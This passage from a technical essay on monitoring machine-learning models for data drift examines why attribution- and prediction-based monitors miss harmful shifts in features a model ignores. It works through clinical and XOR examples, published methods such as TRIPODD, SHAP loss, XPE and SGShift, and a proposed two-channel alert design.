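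By that definition, TRIPODD would raise an alarm in the XOR example and attribute it to $x_1$. With both features set to zero, the model always predicts 0 and is wrong half the time in both datasets. Adding $x_1$ cuts the error to 0% in the reference data and raises it to 100% in the live data. Adding $x_2$ never changes a prediction, so it doesn't reduce the error in either dataset. An engineer who relied on this explanation would look for a fault in $x_1$, which had not drifted.

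### Which combinations published tests cover

The consequences of drift in a feature depend on whether the model uses it and whether it is informative. Here, a feature the model uses is informative if it helps predict the outcome once the other features the model uses are known.

A shift in a feature that a model uses can harm performance even if the feature is uninformative. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied a model that warns of acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They shifted the recorded time of day in the test data by a fixed offset. Performance fell, and it fell further when they also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. A version of the model trained without the time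 stamps was just as accurate on ordinary test data, so the time stamps had not improved accuracy there. The feature that went missing in Google's 2019 incident may be another example, since the model recovered its accuracy after retraining by relying on two other features.

| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Predictions can move, and the error may or may not rise. Taly and Sato's case in which only $x_1$ drifts; Mougan and colleagues' test with a changing correlation. | Predictions can move, and the error may rise. D'Amour and colleagues' shifted time stamps. |
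| Unused | Predictions don't move, but the error may rise. Taly and Sato's XOR example, which is hypothetical. | Neither predictions nor error move. Mougan and colleagues' test with a shifted third feature. |

Mougan and colleagues test a shift in an unused feature, but that feature, the third in their simulation, is also uninformative. Their comparison of detection methods treats not flagging this shift as the correct result, which it is for this feature. They use "uninformative" both for a feature that is independent of the outcome and for one that doesn't change the prediction, which makes it easy to overlook that a feature can be one without the other.

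The experiment would give the same results if the shift were harmful. Suppose the outcome were $x_1x_2 + x_3$ plus noise, instead of $x_1x_2$ plus noise, and the model had left out $x_3$. Adding 1 to $x_3$ would raise the model's mean squared error, excluding noise, from 1 to 2. As in the published results, the inputs would differ between the two datasets but the predictions and attributions would not. A test that rewards a monitor for not flagging shift in an unused feature therefore cannot distinguish a monitor that ignores only irrelevant features from one that ignores every feature the model doesn't use.

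The closest test of the harmful case on real data comes from genetics. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Many variants are almost perfectly correlated, so analysts usually sort them into clusters and keep one from each. The models differed only in which variants they kept. They performed about equally well on the mostly British population they were trained on, but their performance varied far more on people classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

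In the training population, a variant that a model left out added almost nothing, because its neighbour in the cluster carried the same information. The spread probably arose because correlations within clusters are different in other populations, so the omitted variants became informative there. This is a change in $p(u \mid s)$. But D'Amour and colleagues were not testing drift monitors, and the variants that the models used probably also differed in frequency between populations, so some monitors might have raised an alarm.

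### Whether a good model would have used the feature

Even a well-built model can leave out features that help to predict the outcome. It is reasonable to expect a flexible model trained on plenty of representative data to find these features, so that the ones it doesn't use are irrelevant. There are four common reasons why this expectation fails.

The simplest reason a model might not use an informative feature is that the feature did not vary in the reference data. In the XOR example, $x_2$ is always 0 in the reference data, so it cannot improve any prediction there, and no training method could discover its effect from that data. The feature becomes decisive after the shift. Only knowledge of how outcomes arise, or outcomes from cases with $x_2 = 1$, could reveal its effect.

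Rare values are almost as bad. With the flag on 5% of patients, a model that used it would have had a Brier score of 0.0975 on the reference data, compared with 0.102 without it. With the flag on 1% of patients, the improvement would have been about 0.001. The improvement is small because it counts only the patients who had the flag at the time, so the harm can be large later if the flag becomes common.

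The second reason is that teams and algorithms drop features on purpose. A Lasso drops a feature that is unrelated to the others when its covariance with the outcome, after rescaling the feature to a variance of 1, is smaller than the penalty. For the flag, this covariance is 0.065 when 5% of patients have the flag and 0.15 when half do. A Lasso with a penalty of 0.1 would therefore drop the flag if trained on the reference data and keep it if trained on the live data. Clustering genetic variants is a similar deliberate choice.

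Third, the law or a company's policy may forbid using the feature, as with the lender that leaves out age. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) notes that the distribution of a sensitive attribute often changes when samples are selected differently, for example when rural and urban hospitals treat different populations. The shift may be partly visible through used features related to the excluded one. Mougan and colleagues' detector responded to an unseen ethnic group in this way, although ethnicity was not among the model's inputs.

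### When training prefers an easier cue

Fourth, a model may ignore a feature even if it was available, varied and highly predictive during training. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested networks on images that joined a handwritten digit and a photograph. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other a one and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using the digit alone. Randomising the photographs had essentially no effect on their outputs, although a network trained on only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

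That case doesn't quite answer the objection. The digit already determined the class, so the photograph was redundant and a model had no reason to use it. Shah and colleagues ran a stronger test on synthetic data with one simple feature that allowed only 95% accuracy. Each of the other features allowed 100%, but required a more complicated boundary because the two classes alternated in seven bands along it. The networks relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% on test data, and searching over learning rates and other training settings did not help. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%, so they were large enough and had enough data to learn from the others.

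These complex features are informative but unused, as in the harmful cell of the table. Shah and colleagues randomised them without changing the outcomes, so accuracy stayed the same. This was not covariate shift, which could lower accuracy. The simple feature is ambiguous for a tenth of the cases, and the networks are wrong on half of those. If the complex features shifted so that the networks were wrong on all the ambiguous cases, the error would rise from 5% to 10% without any change in the simple feature's distribution. Shah and colleagues warn that methods which detect shifts from a model's outputs may fail because of this bias towards simple features. They also note that a network can remain highly confident when several complex features contradict the simple one, which is a problem for monitors based on confidence.

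Theory suggests that the effect is not limited to one experiment. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) shows, for one class of data and networks with a single hidden layer, that if one feature separates the classes with a straight boundary, the network relies on it almost exclusively, however many other features separate them with curved boundaries. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that on data with an XOR-like pattern, simplicity bias grows stronger in the later stages of training, so training for longer may make the problem worse.

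Shah and colleagues built their datasets to produce a clear contrast, and they only conjecture that the pattern holds more widely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do respond to the photographs in the same digit-and-photograph task. So the bias is a tendency of standard training, and networks can represent the complex feature.

*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) appears to describe the same tendency in scientific images. Infrared images record a spectrum at each point. A model can classify most training examples correctly from the spectrum alone, with a mean accuracy of 82.6%, and the remaining errors do little to make it learn spatial structure as well. On harder examples, models for conventionally stained images turned to other cues such as texture, while the infrared models did so weakly or not at all.

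The amount of data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the data. A model $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe, and its imperfect probabilities cost $D(p)$ extra bits for each outcome. With $N$ training cases, the learner picks the model with the smallest

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

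A complex feature adds to the first term and reduces the second, so it is worth including only when there are enough cases. In the clinical example, the flag reduces the second term by about 0.021 bits per patient when 5% of patients have it. If including it adds 100 bits to the first term, the ideal learner starts to use it at about 4,800 patients. If half the patients had the flag, the reduction would be 0.091 bits per patient, and 1,100 patients would be enough. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits and found that networks moved from one kind of feature to another in the same order as the ideal learner. A model trained on a small hospital's records may therefore ignore a flag that a model trained on a national dataset would use.

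Chance also plays a part. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* when it could produce any of many equally good models, an instance of the Rashomon effect. In the kidney-injury study, they trained 15 versions that differed only in network type and random seed. All scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on their main measure of performance, but two versions that differed only in the seed responded to the shifted time stamps to very different degrees.

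A feature's row in the table can therefore depend on the seed. If one version of a model uses the rehabilitation flag and another ignores it, only the first will show prediction drift when the beds close. A team that judged its monitor by how few alerts it raised would prefer the second version, although that is the one whose estimates are now wrong.

### Drift that does no harm

Ignoring shifts in unused features is still usually right if most of them are irrelevant, as they may well be in a database with hundreds of columns. In the clinical example, the harm is the change in the share of patients with the flag multiplied by the difference in risk between patients with and without it. If the flag had raised the risk of return from 10% to 11% instead of 40%, the same closure would have raised the true risk by less than half a percentage point.

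A drift alarm is also unnecessary when a data feed fails for a feature the model ignores. If a software update leaves the rehabilitation flag blank for every patient, the column changes completely, but the patients' risks do not. A model that ignores the column performs as before, while one that uses it would make worse predictions. Ignoring a feature can also help when no feed is broken. Marty and colleagues find that limited data can protect a model by keeping the learner from picking up complex cues that are predictive in the training data but unreliable elsewhere. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise describes the preference for simple functions as generally beneficial, although it can lead models to rely on shortcuts.

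Even a shift in an informative unused feature can be benign. If the hospital had opened more rehabilitation beds and the flag had disappeared, the true risk would have fallen to 10%. The model would have overestimated the risk slightly, but its Brier score would have fallen from 0.102 to 0.090. In other cases the average error doesn't change. Suppose the outcome is $s + u$, where $u$ is equally often +1 and −1 in the reference data, and the model predicts $s$. Every prediction is wrong by 1, so the mean squared error is 1 however often $u$ is +1. But if $u$ becomes +1 in 90% of live cases, the predictions are too low by 0.8 on average. This shift is benign by the definition of harm used for monitoring, but it would harm a lender that set its reserves by the average prediction.

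Drift in features the model uses can also be harmless. In a counterpart to their XOR example, Taly and Sato let the live data consist only of cases with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The share of cases with $x_1 = 1$ doubles from 50% to 100%, the predictions shift by the same amount, and the model is still right every time. In an example from Panda and colleagues, new cases lie far from a classifier's decision boundary, on the correct side. A prediction monitor would raise an alarm in both examples. Taly and Sato advise teams to monitor feature distributions as well as attributions. In the original XOR example, this would catch the change in $x_2$, but it would also raise an alarm for the blank column and every irrelevant feature that drifts.

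## Weighting by effect on error, and what an unweighted test adds

A monitor could weight each feature's shift by its effect on the model's error instead of on the model's output. In the clinical example, the rehabilitation flag has no effect on the model's estimates, so model-aware measures give it no weight. But the model's expected Brier score is 0.321 for patients with the flag and 0.090 for those without it. Each additional percentage point of patients with the flag raises the overall score by about 0.0023, and a monitor using this as the flag's weight would have raised an alarm when the beds closed.

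Several published methods measure a feature's effect on error. They differ in the outcomes they require, and most still assign no effect to features that the model doesn't use.

### Shapley values of the loss

The *loss* of a prediction is a number for how wrong it is, such as the squared error. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, apply the Shapley formula to a model's loss on a case instead of to its prediction. The attributions then add up to

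$$\sum_i \phi_i = L(f(x), y) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(X), y)\bigr],$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the outcome of the case, and $X$ is a reference case drawn at random. A feature that moves the prediction closer to the outcome gets a negative value.

Suppose a model predicts that an operation takes 80 minutes in room 6 and 100 minutes in any other room, and hardly any reference operations took place in room 6. If an operation there takes 75 minutes, the squared error is 25, compared with 625 for a prediction of 100 minutes, so the room gets an attribution of about −600. If a software fault then swaps the room labels, an operation recorded in room 6 may take 120 minutes. The squared error is then 1,600 instead of 400, so the attribution is about +1,200.

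Lundberg and colleagues tried this on 147,000 hospital procedures. Their model used 2,185 features to predict how long each procedure would take. They trained it on the first year of data and treated the next three years as deployment. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13. The swap did not visibly change the model's overall error, probably because it affected only a small share of procedures, but it abruptly changed the loss attribution of the room 6 feature.

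The plots also showed two problems that nobody had planted. The attribution of general anaesthesia spiked soon after the deployment period began, because a temporary configuration fault in the record system had affected some procedures. The attribution of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, rose gradually until the feature made predictions worse, because new technology and staffing changes had altered how long operations to treat the disorder took. This is good evidence that loss attributions can locate faults. However, Lundberg and colleagues show plots for only three of the 2,185 features and don't report how many other attributions changed without an underlying problem.

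The method needs outcomes for the live data. The length of a procedure is known as soon as the patient leaves the room, but a hospital that predicts whether patients return within 30 days would detect each fault a month late.

*Use SHAP loss values to debug/monitor your model* (Towards Data Science) tested the SHAP package's monitoring plot, which marks a change when a t-test finds a difference between earlier and later attributions. The article split census data at random into training and test cases, so nothing had drifted, and treated the test cases as new data. The plot still marked changes in three features, one with a p-value of about $10^{-27}$. The article had filled in missing features from 100 training cases for one set and 100 test cases for the other. The changes disappeared when both sets used the same 100 cases.

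The plot also repeats its test after every 50 cases, about 650 times per feature on these data. It corrects for the number of features but not for the number of repeated tests, so it would raise too many false alarms even with a consistent background.

Loss attributions don't reveal drift in unused features. If a feature cannot change the prediction, it cannot change the loss, so its interventional attribution is zero. In the XOR example, the attribution of $x_1$ changes from reducing the error by half to increasing it by half, although only $x_2$ has drifted.

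### Comparing a feature's effect on error between two periods

TRIPODD, the test that wrongly attributed the XOR failure to $x_1$, also needs outcomes for both old and new data. Panda and colleagues tested it on streams of data, retraining the model whenever the test raised an alarm. On an electricity dataset, the model's average accuracy was 77.6% with TRIPODD and 74.7% with the next best detector. On airline data, the detector KSWIN did better than TRIPODD, at 59.7% compared with 57.2%.

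TRIPODD identified features well when the relation between inputs and outcome changed. In one simulation, the outcome first depended on whether exactly one of two features was 1, then changed to depend on only one of them. TRIPODD picked out the right features every time, while tests of the input distributions picked out none of them.

But TRIPODD can raise an alarm when the model's error has not changed. In Taly and Sato's example of a benign shift, every live case has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the model is always right in both the reference and live data. With both features set to zero, the model predicts 0, which is wrong in half the reference cases and all the live cases. Adding $x_1$ removes all these errors, so the feature's effect on the error is larger in the live data, and with enough data TRIPODD raises an alarm.

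*Explainable Federated Learning*, by Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, describes a related method for *federated learning*, in which several organisations, or clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. A server raises alarms by comparing the distribution of the clients' losses in the current round of training with the distribution in recent rounds. SAGE values divide the model's average loss among its features, and the method calculates them only after an alarm, to find the features responsible. Each client calculates them on its own cases, so each needs recent outcomes.

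On six datasets, the detector scored an average F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.78 for CUSUM, a standard method that adds up small deviations over time. It raised alarms after 1.9 rounds on average, and CUSUM after 3.0. Much of this advantage probably came from comparing the clients' losses separately, because CUSUM received only the overall loss.

For the diagnosis, Jagtani and colleagues scored each method 1 if it ranked the drifted feature first, 0.5 if second, and so on. Ranking features by the change in their average SAGE value scored 0.81. Ranking them by the change in ordinary Shapley values, which explain predictions rather than losses, scored 0.85, so attributing the loss had no clear advantage here. In four of the six tests, the drift was noise in a single feature, which affects predictions as well as errors.

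In one simulation, salary was irrelevant to the outcome at first and important later. Its SAGE value rose only because the clients kept training the model, which then started to use salary. A model left unchanged after deployment would have kept ignoring salary, and the SAGE value would have stayed at zero.

### Estimating the loss from reference outcomes

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, attribute a change in loss to features without using live outcomes. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), has three steps.

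1. It matches live cases with reference cases in a way that keeps the total distance between partners as small as possible. This is called *optimal transport*.
2. It gives each live case the known outcome of its partner and computes the model's loss.
3. It replaces some of the live case's feature values with its partner's and computes the loss again. Doing this for different sets of features gives a Shapley value for each feature's shift.

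XPE assumes that a shift changes a case's features but not its outcome, as dirt on a camera lens changes the picture of a digit but not which digit it is. Decker and colleagues prove that if partners' outcome probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated loss is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true loss.

They altered images in eight ways, such as adding fog or spatter, then restored sets of pixels to measure how much of the loss this removed. The loss removed correlated with XPE's scores for those pixels at between 0.25 and 0.82. They also tested a version of importance-weighted drift, which keeps a pixel's attribution if the pixel has drifted and sets it to 0 otherwise. Its correlations were between −0.04 and 0.31, and XPE did better in all 32 combinations of dataset and alteration. This is direct evidence against weighting drift by importance,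 but it concerns single images, whereas a monitor averages over many cases.

XPE did much worse on tabular data. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the average. The correlation between XPE's scores and the true change in loss was 0.43 in one of eight tests and at most 0.12 in the others. XPE still beat importance-weighted drift in every test, but a correlation of 0.1 is of little practical use.

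A second version replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's predictions, so it doesn't need outcomes. It works only if the model becomes less certain when it is wrong more often, and a model that ignores the relevant feature won't do this.

XPE would miss the failure in the clinical example. The share of patients with the flag rises from 5% to 50%, so at least 45% of live patients have the flag but are matched with a partner who doesn't. Their true risk is 40%, but their partners' is 10%, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the bound of 0.6 is uninformative. Because the matching uses every reference patient equally often, 11.5% of the assigned outcomes are returns, as in the reference data, and the estimated Brier score stays at 0.102.

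### Learning a correction to the model

SGShift, from Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, can give credit to an unused feature, but it needs outcomes for both datasets. It keeps the deployed model $h$ fixed and uses the live outcomes to learn a correction,

$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{live}}[Y \mid x]\bigr) = h(x) + \delta^\top x,$$

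where $g$ converts the expected outcome to the model's scale, for instance log-odds. A penalty sets most of the entries of $\delta$ to zero, and the features that remain explain why the model fails.

The correction can include features the model does not use. If the hospital includes the rehabilitation flag, SGShift should estimate that it multiplies the odds of return by about six, since the odds are 1 to 9 without the flag and 2 to 3 with it. It would label this concept shift, although the flag had the same effect in the reference data. A variant, SGShift-A, fits a second correction shared by both datasets, which should absorb the flag's effect. The hospital would then see that its model had always been wrong about these patients.

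Lyu and colleagues changed the effects of randomly chosen features in three medical datasets. The best version of their method, which compares each feature with an artificial decoy to limit false discoveries, ranked changed features above unchanged ones with an average AUC between 0.82 and 0.99. On hospital cost data, it found over half the changed features with 100 live outcomes and over 85% with 500, while wrongly selecting 5% of the others. So a team doesn't need a full set of outcomes to identify which features are responsible for a failure.

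### A second model that predicts the error

A simpler method gives unused features a weight without needing live outcomes. It trains a second model, here called the *error model*, to predict the deployed model's error.

1. The team takes reference cases that the deployed model did not train on, and computes its loss on each.
2. It trains the error model to predict this loss from every recorded feature, including those the deployed model ignores. The result is an estimate of the conditional risk.
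3. It averages the error model's output over the live cases.
4. It does the same for many random batches of reference cases, and raises an alarm if the live average is higher than nearly all of them.

In the clinical example, the average output of a perfect error model is 0.102 in the reference data. After the beds close, it rises to $0.5 \times 0.321 + 0.5 \times 0.090 = 0.206$, the true Brier score. With batches of 200 patients, an average above about 0.11 would be unusual if nothing had changed, so the team would get an alarm straight away instead of a month later.

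In practice, the team has to estimate the error model's numbers from limited data. If it has 1,000 reference patients in this score band, only 50 have the flag, and the estimated rise of 0.104 has a standard error of about 0.024. If only ten had the flag, the standard error would be about 0.06, and the team could hardly distinguish the rise from chance.

The error model assumes that the shift is covariate shift in the recorded features, and that the live cases resemble some of the reference cases. Garg and colleagues show why the error model needs every recorded feature. One can estimate the live error from a summary of the inputs only if the summary contains all the information needed to predict the outcome. The features the monitored model uses don't meet this condition if an unused feature also helps predict the outcome.

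Statisticians have studied closely related estimates. Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, estimate a model's error on new cases whose features are known but whose outcomes are not. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a test for changes in the distribution of errors instead of inputs. The test runs after every new case and controls the false alarm rate.

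The reference outcomes can be a biased selection, as when a lender knows only whether accepted applicants repaid. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both this selection bias and covariate shift. In tests on intensive-care records, their estimate followed the true error more closely than estimates that corrected for only one of the two.

If the error model can learn that the flag matters, the team should often add the flag to the first model instead. But a lender that may not use age to make decisions might still be allowed to use it to check them. A rare flag also improves average accuracy so little that the team may reasonably have left it out.

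The error model can also leave out the feature for the same reasons as the first model. In the clinical example, the rescaled flag's covariance with the loss is only 0.050, so a Lasso that drops the flag from the first model would also drop it from the error model. Comparing the loss across the values of each unused feature separately is safer, although it misses effects that appear only in combinations of features.

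The error model can also raise false alarms. If a software fault sets the rehabilitation flag for every patient, the error model predicts a Brier score of 0.321, but the deployed model does not use the flag, so its performance is unchanged.

### What the reference data must contain

Whether the error model can detect a harmful shift in an unused feature depends on what the team recorded and how much it varied.

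| Unused feature | Error model | Unweighted test |
|---|---|---|
| Varied in the reference data (rehabilitation flag) | Can estimate the rise in error | Detects the shift, but not whether it does harm |
| Constant in the reference data ($x_2$ in the XOR example) | Cannot learn the effect | Detects the shift, but not whether it does harm |
| Never recorded | Detects nothing | Detects nothing |

In the XOR example, the deployed model is right in every reference case, so the error model learns to predict zero error everywhere. It also predicts zero error for the live cases, all of which the deployed model gets wrong. No choice of error model would fix this, because the reference data are equally compatible with a change in $x_2$ being harmless. An unweighted test, however, would raise an alarm at once.

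If the hospital had never recorded who went home without a rehabilitation place, the closure would have left every column unchanged. Neither method would have raised an alarm unless the missing information was related to something in the records. The hospital would have found out a month later, when far more patients had returned than the model predicted. Adding information from outside the patient records, such as the number of open beds, might help.

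The error model also fails under concept shift in the strict sense, which may be common. Lyu and colleagues found that reweighting the data to correct for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the performance that models lost on their three medical datasets, while SGShift's corrections recovered 90% using less than a third of the features. The comparison is not entirely fair, since they think the samples were probably too small for reweighting to work well. Still, it suggests that an error model would have missed much of the performance loss in these datasets.

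### Two channels for alerts

A team can combine the strengths of both approaches by sending their alerts to different places.

The urgent channel carries prediction drift, attribution drift and the error model's estimate. All three depend on the deployed model, so an alarm means that the model's predictions have changed, that it relies on its features differently, or that it is probably wrong more often. Someone investigates the alarm the same day.

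The slow channel uses an unweighted test on every recorded feature, including those the model doesn't use. Its alerts go to a regular review, perhaps weekly. For each shifted feature, the reviewers check for a known cause, such as a broken feed, and for live values that were rare or absent in the reference data. If they can't rule out harm, they obtain outcomes for a few of the cases with those values.

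A few outcomes are often enough to show whether the model is wrong, because the test shows which cases to check. Suppose the hospital follows up 20 patients with the rehabilitation flag and treats six or more returns as evidence that the model is wrong. That would happen about 2% of the time if the model's estimate of 11.5% were right, but it happens 87% of the time at the true risk of 40%. If the hospital instead followed 20 patients chosen at random, half of whom have the flag, their average risk would be 25% and the group would reach six returns only 38% of the time.

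The follow-up still takes 30 days here, and it would take far longer for a loan. A lender could look for earlier signs, such as a missed first payment.

### What the slow channel costs

Chance alone causes few false alarms if the team corrects for the number of features. A weekly test with a 5% chance of any false alarm raises two or three a year.

The main drawback of an unweighted test is that it flags real but harmless changes. Panda and colleagues ran two tests of the input features on five real datasets, one on each feature separately and one on each feature given the others. Both raised an alarm at every new window on all five datasets. If alerts from significance tests went to a scheduled review, nearly every review would therefore have some to examine. Reviewers would do better to rank features by the size of the shift and set a minimum, such as a population stability index (PSI)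 of 0.25.

If ten features a month pass this filter and the reviewers can't explain any of them, checking 20 outcomes for each takes 200 outcomes a month. With the six-in-twenty rule, about one feature every five months would look harmful by chance, in addition to any that really are harmful.

This effort is arguably wasted on most models. A team that can collect 200 outcomes a month could take them from random cases and measure the error directly, which could catch every kind of harmful shift, including concept shift and changes in features nobody recorded. The random sample is better when a shift affects many cases. In the clinical example, 200 random patients would include about 50 who returned instead of the expected 23, which is clear evidence of a shift. But if only 2% of patients had the flag, a random sample of 200 would include about four of them, too few to detect the shift, so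 the targeted sample is better when a shift affects a small group.

The slow channel is also unnecessary if outcomes arrive within days, since the team can wait for them. People may stop reading reports that nearly always describe harmless changes, which is the problem that model-aware measures were meant to solve. A team with few outcomes and hundreds of irrelevant columns might sensibly restrict the slow channel to features that experts believe affect the outcome.

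### What vendors recommend

Taly and Sato advise monitoring feature distributions as well as attributions, which is close to this design. They say these are the two main measures Google's engineers use when outcomes are missing. They don't propose treating alerts from one measure as more urgent than alerts from the other. In the command they describe for Google's service, a team sets separate thresholds for distributions and attributions but gives one list of email addresses, so it would have to pick out the urgent alerts itself.

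Decker and colleagues are more sceptical of unweighted tests. They argue that such tests don't explain why a model fails or what to do about it, and that retraining, the usual response, is useless if the cause is a defective sensor. This counts against acting on the test alone, and the slow channel avoids doing so by checking outcomes first.

Among the commercial tools, DataRobot's chart, which marks some features red and others yellow, comes closest to the two channels. But a team that wanted a warning about something like the rehabilitation flag would probably have to add it to the tracked features by hand.
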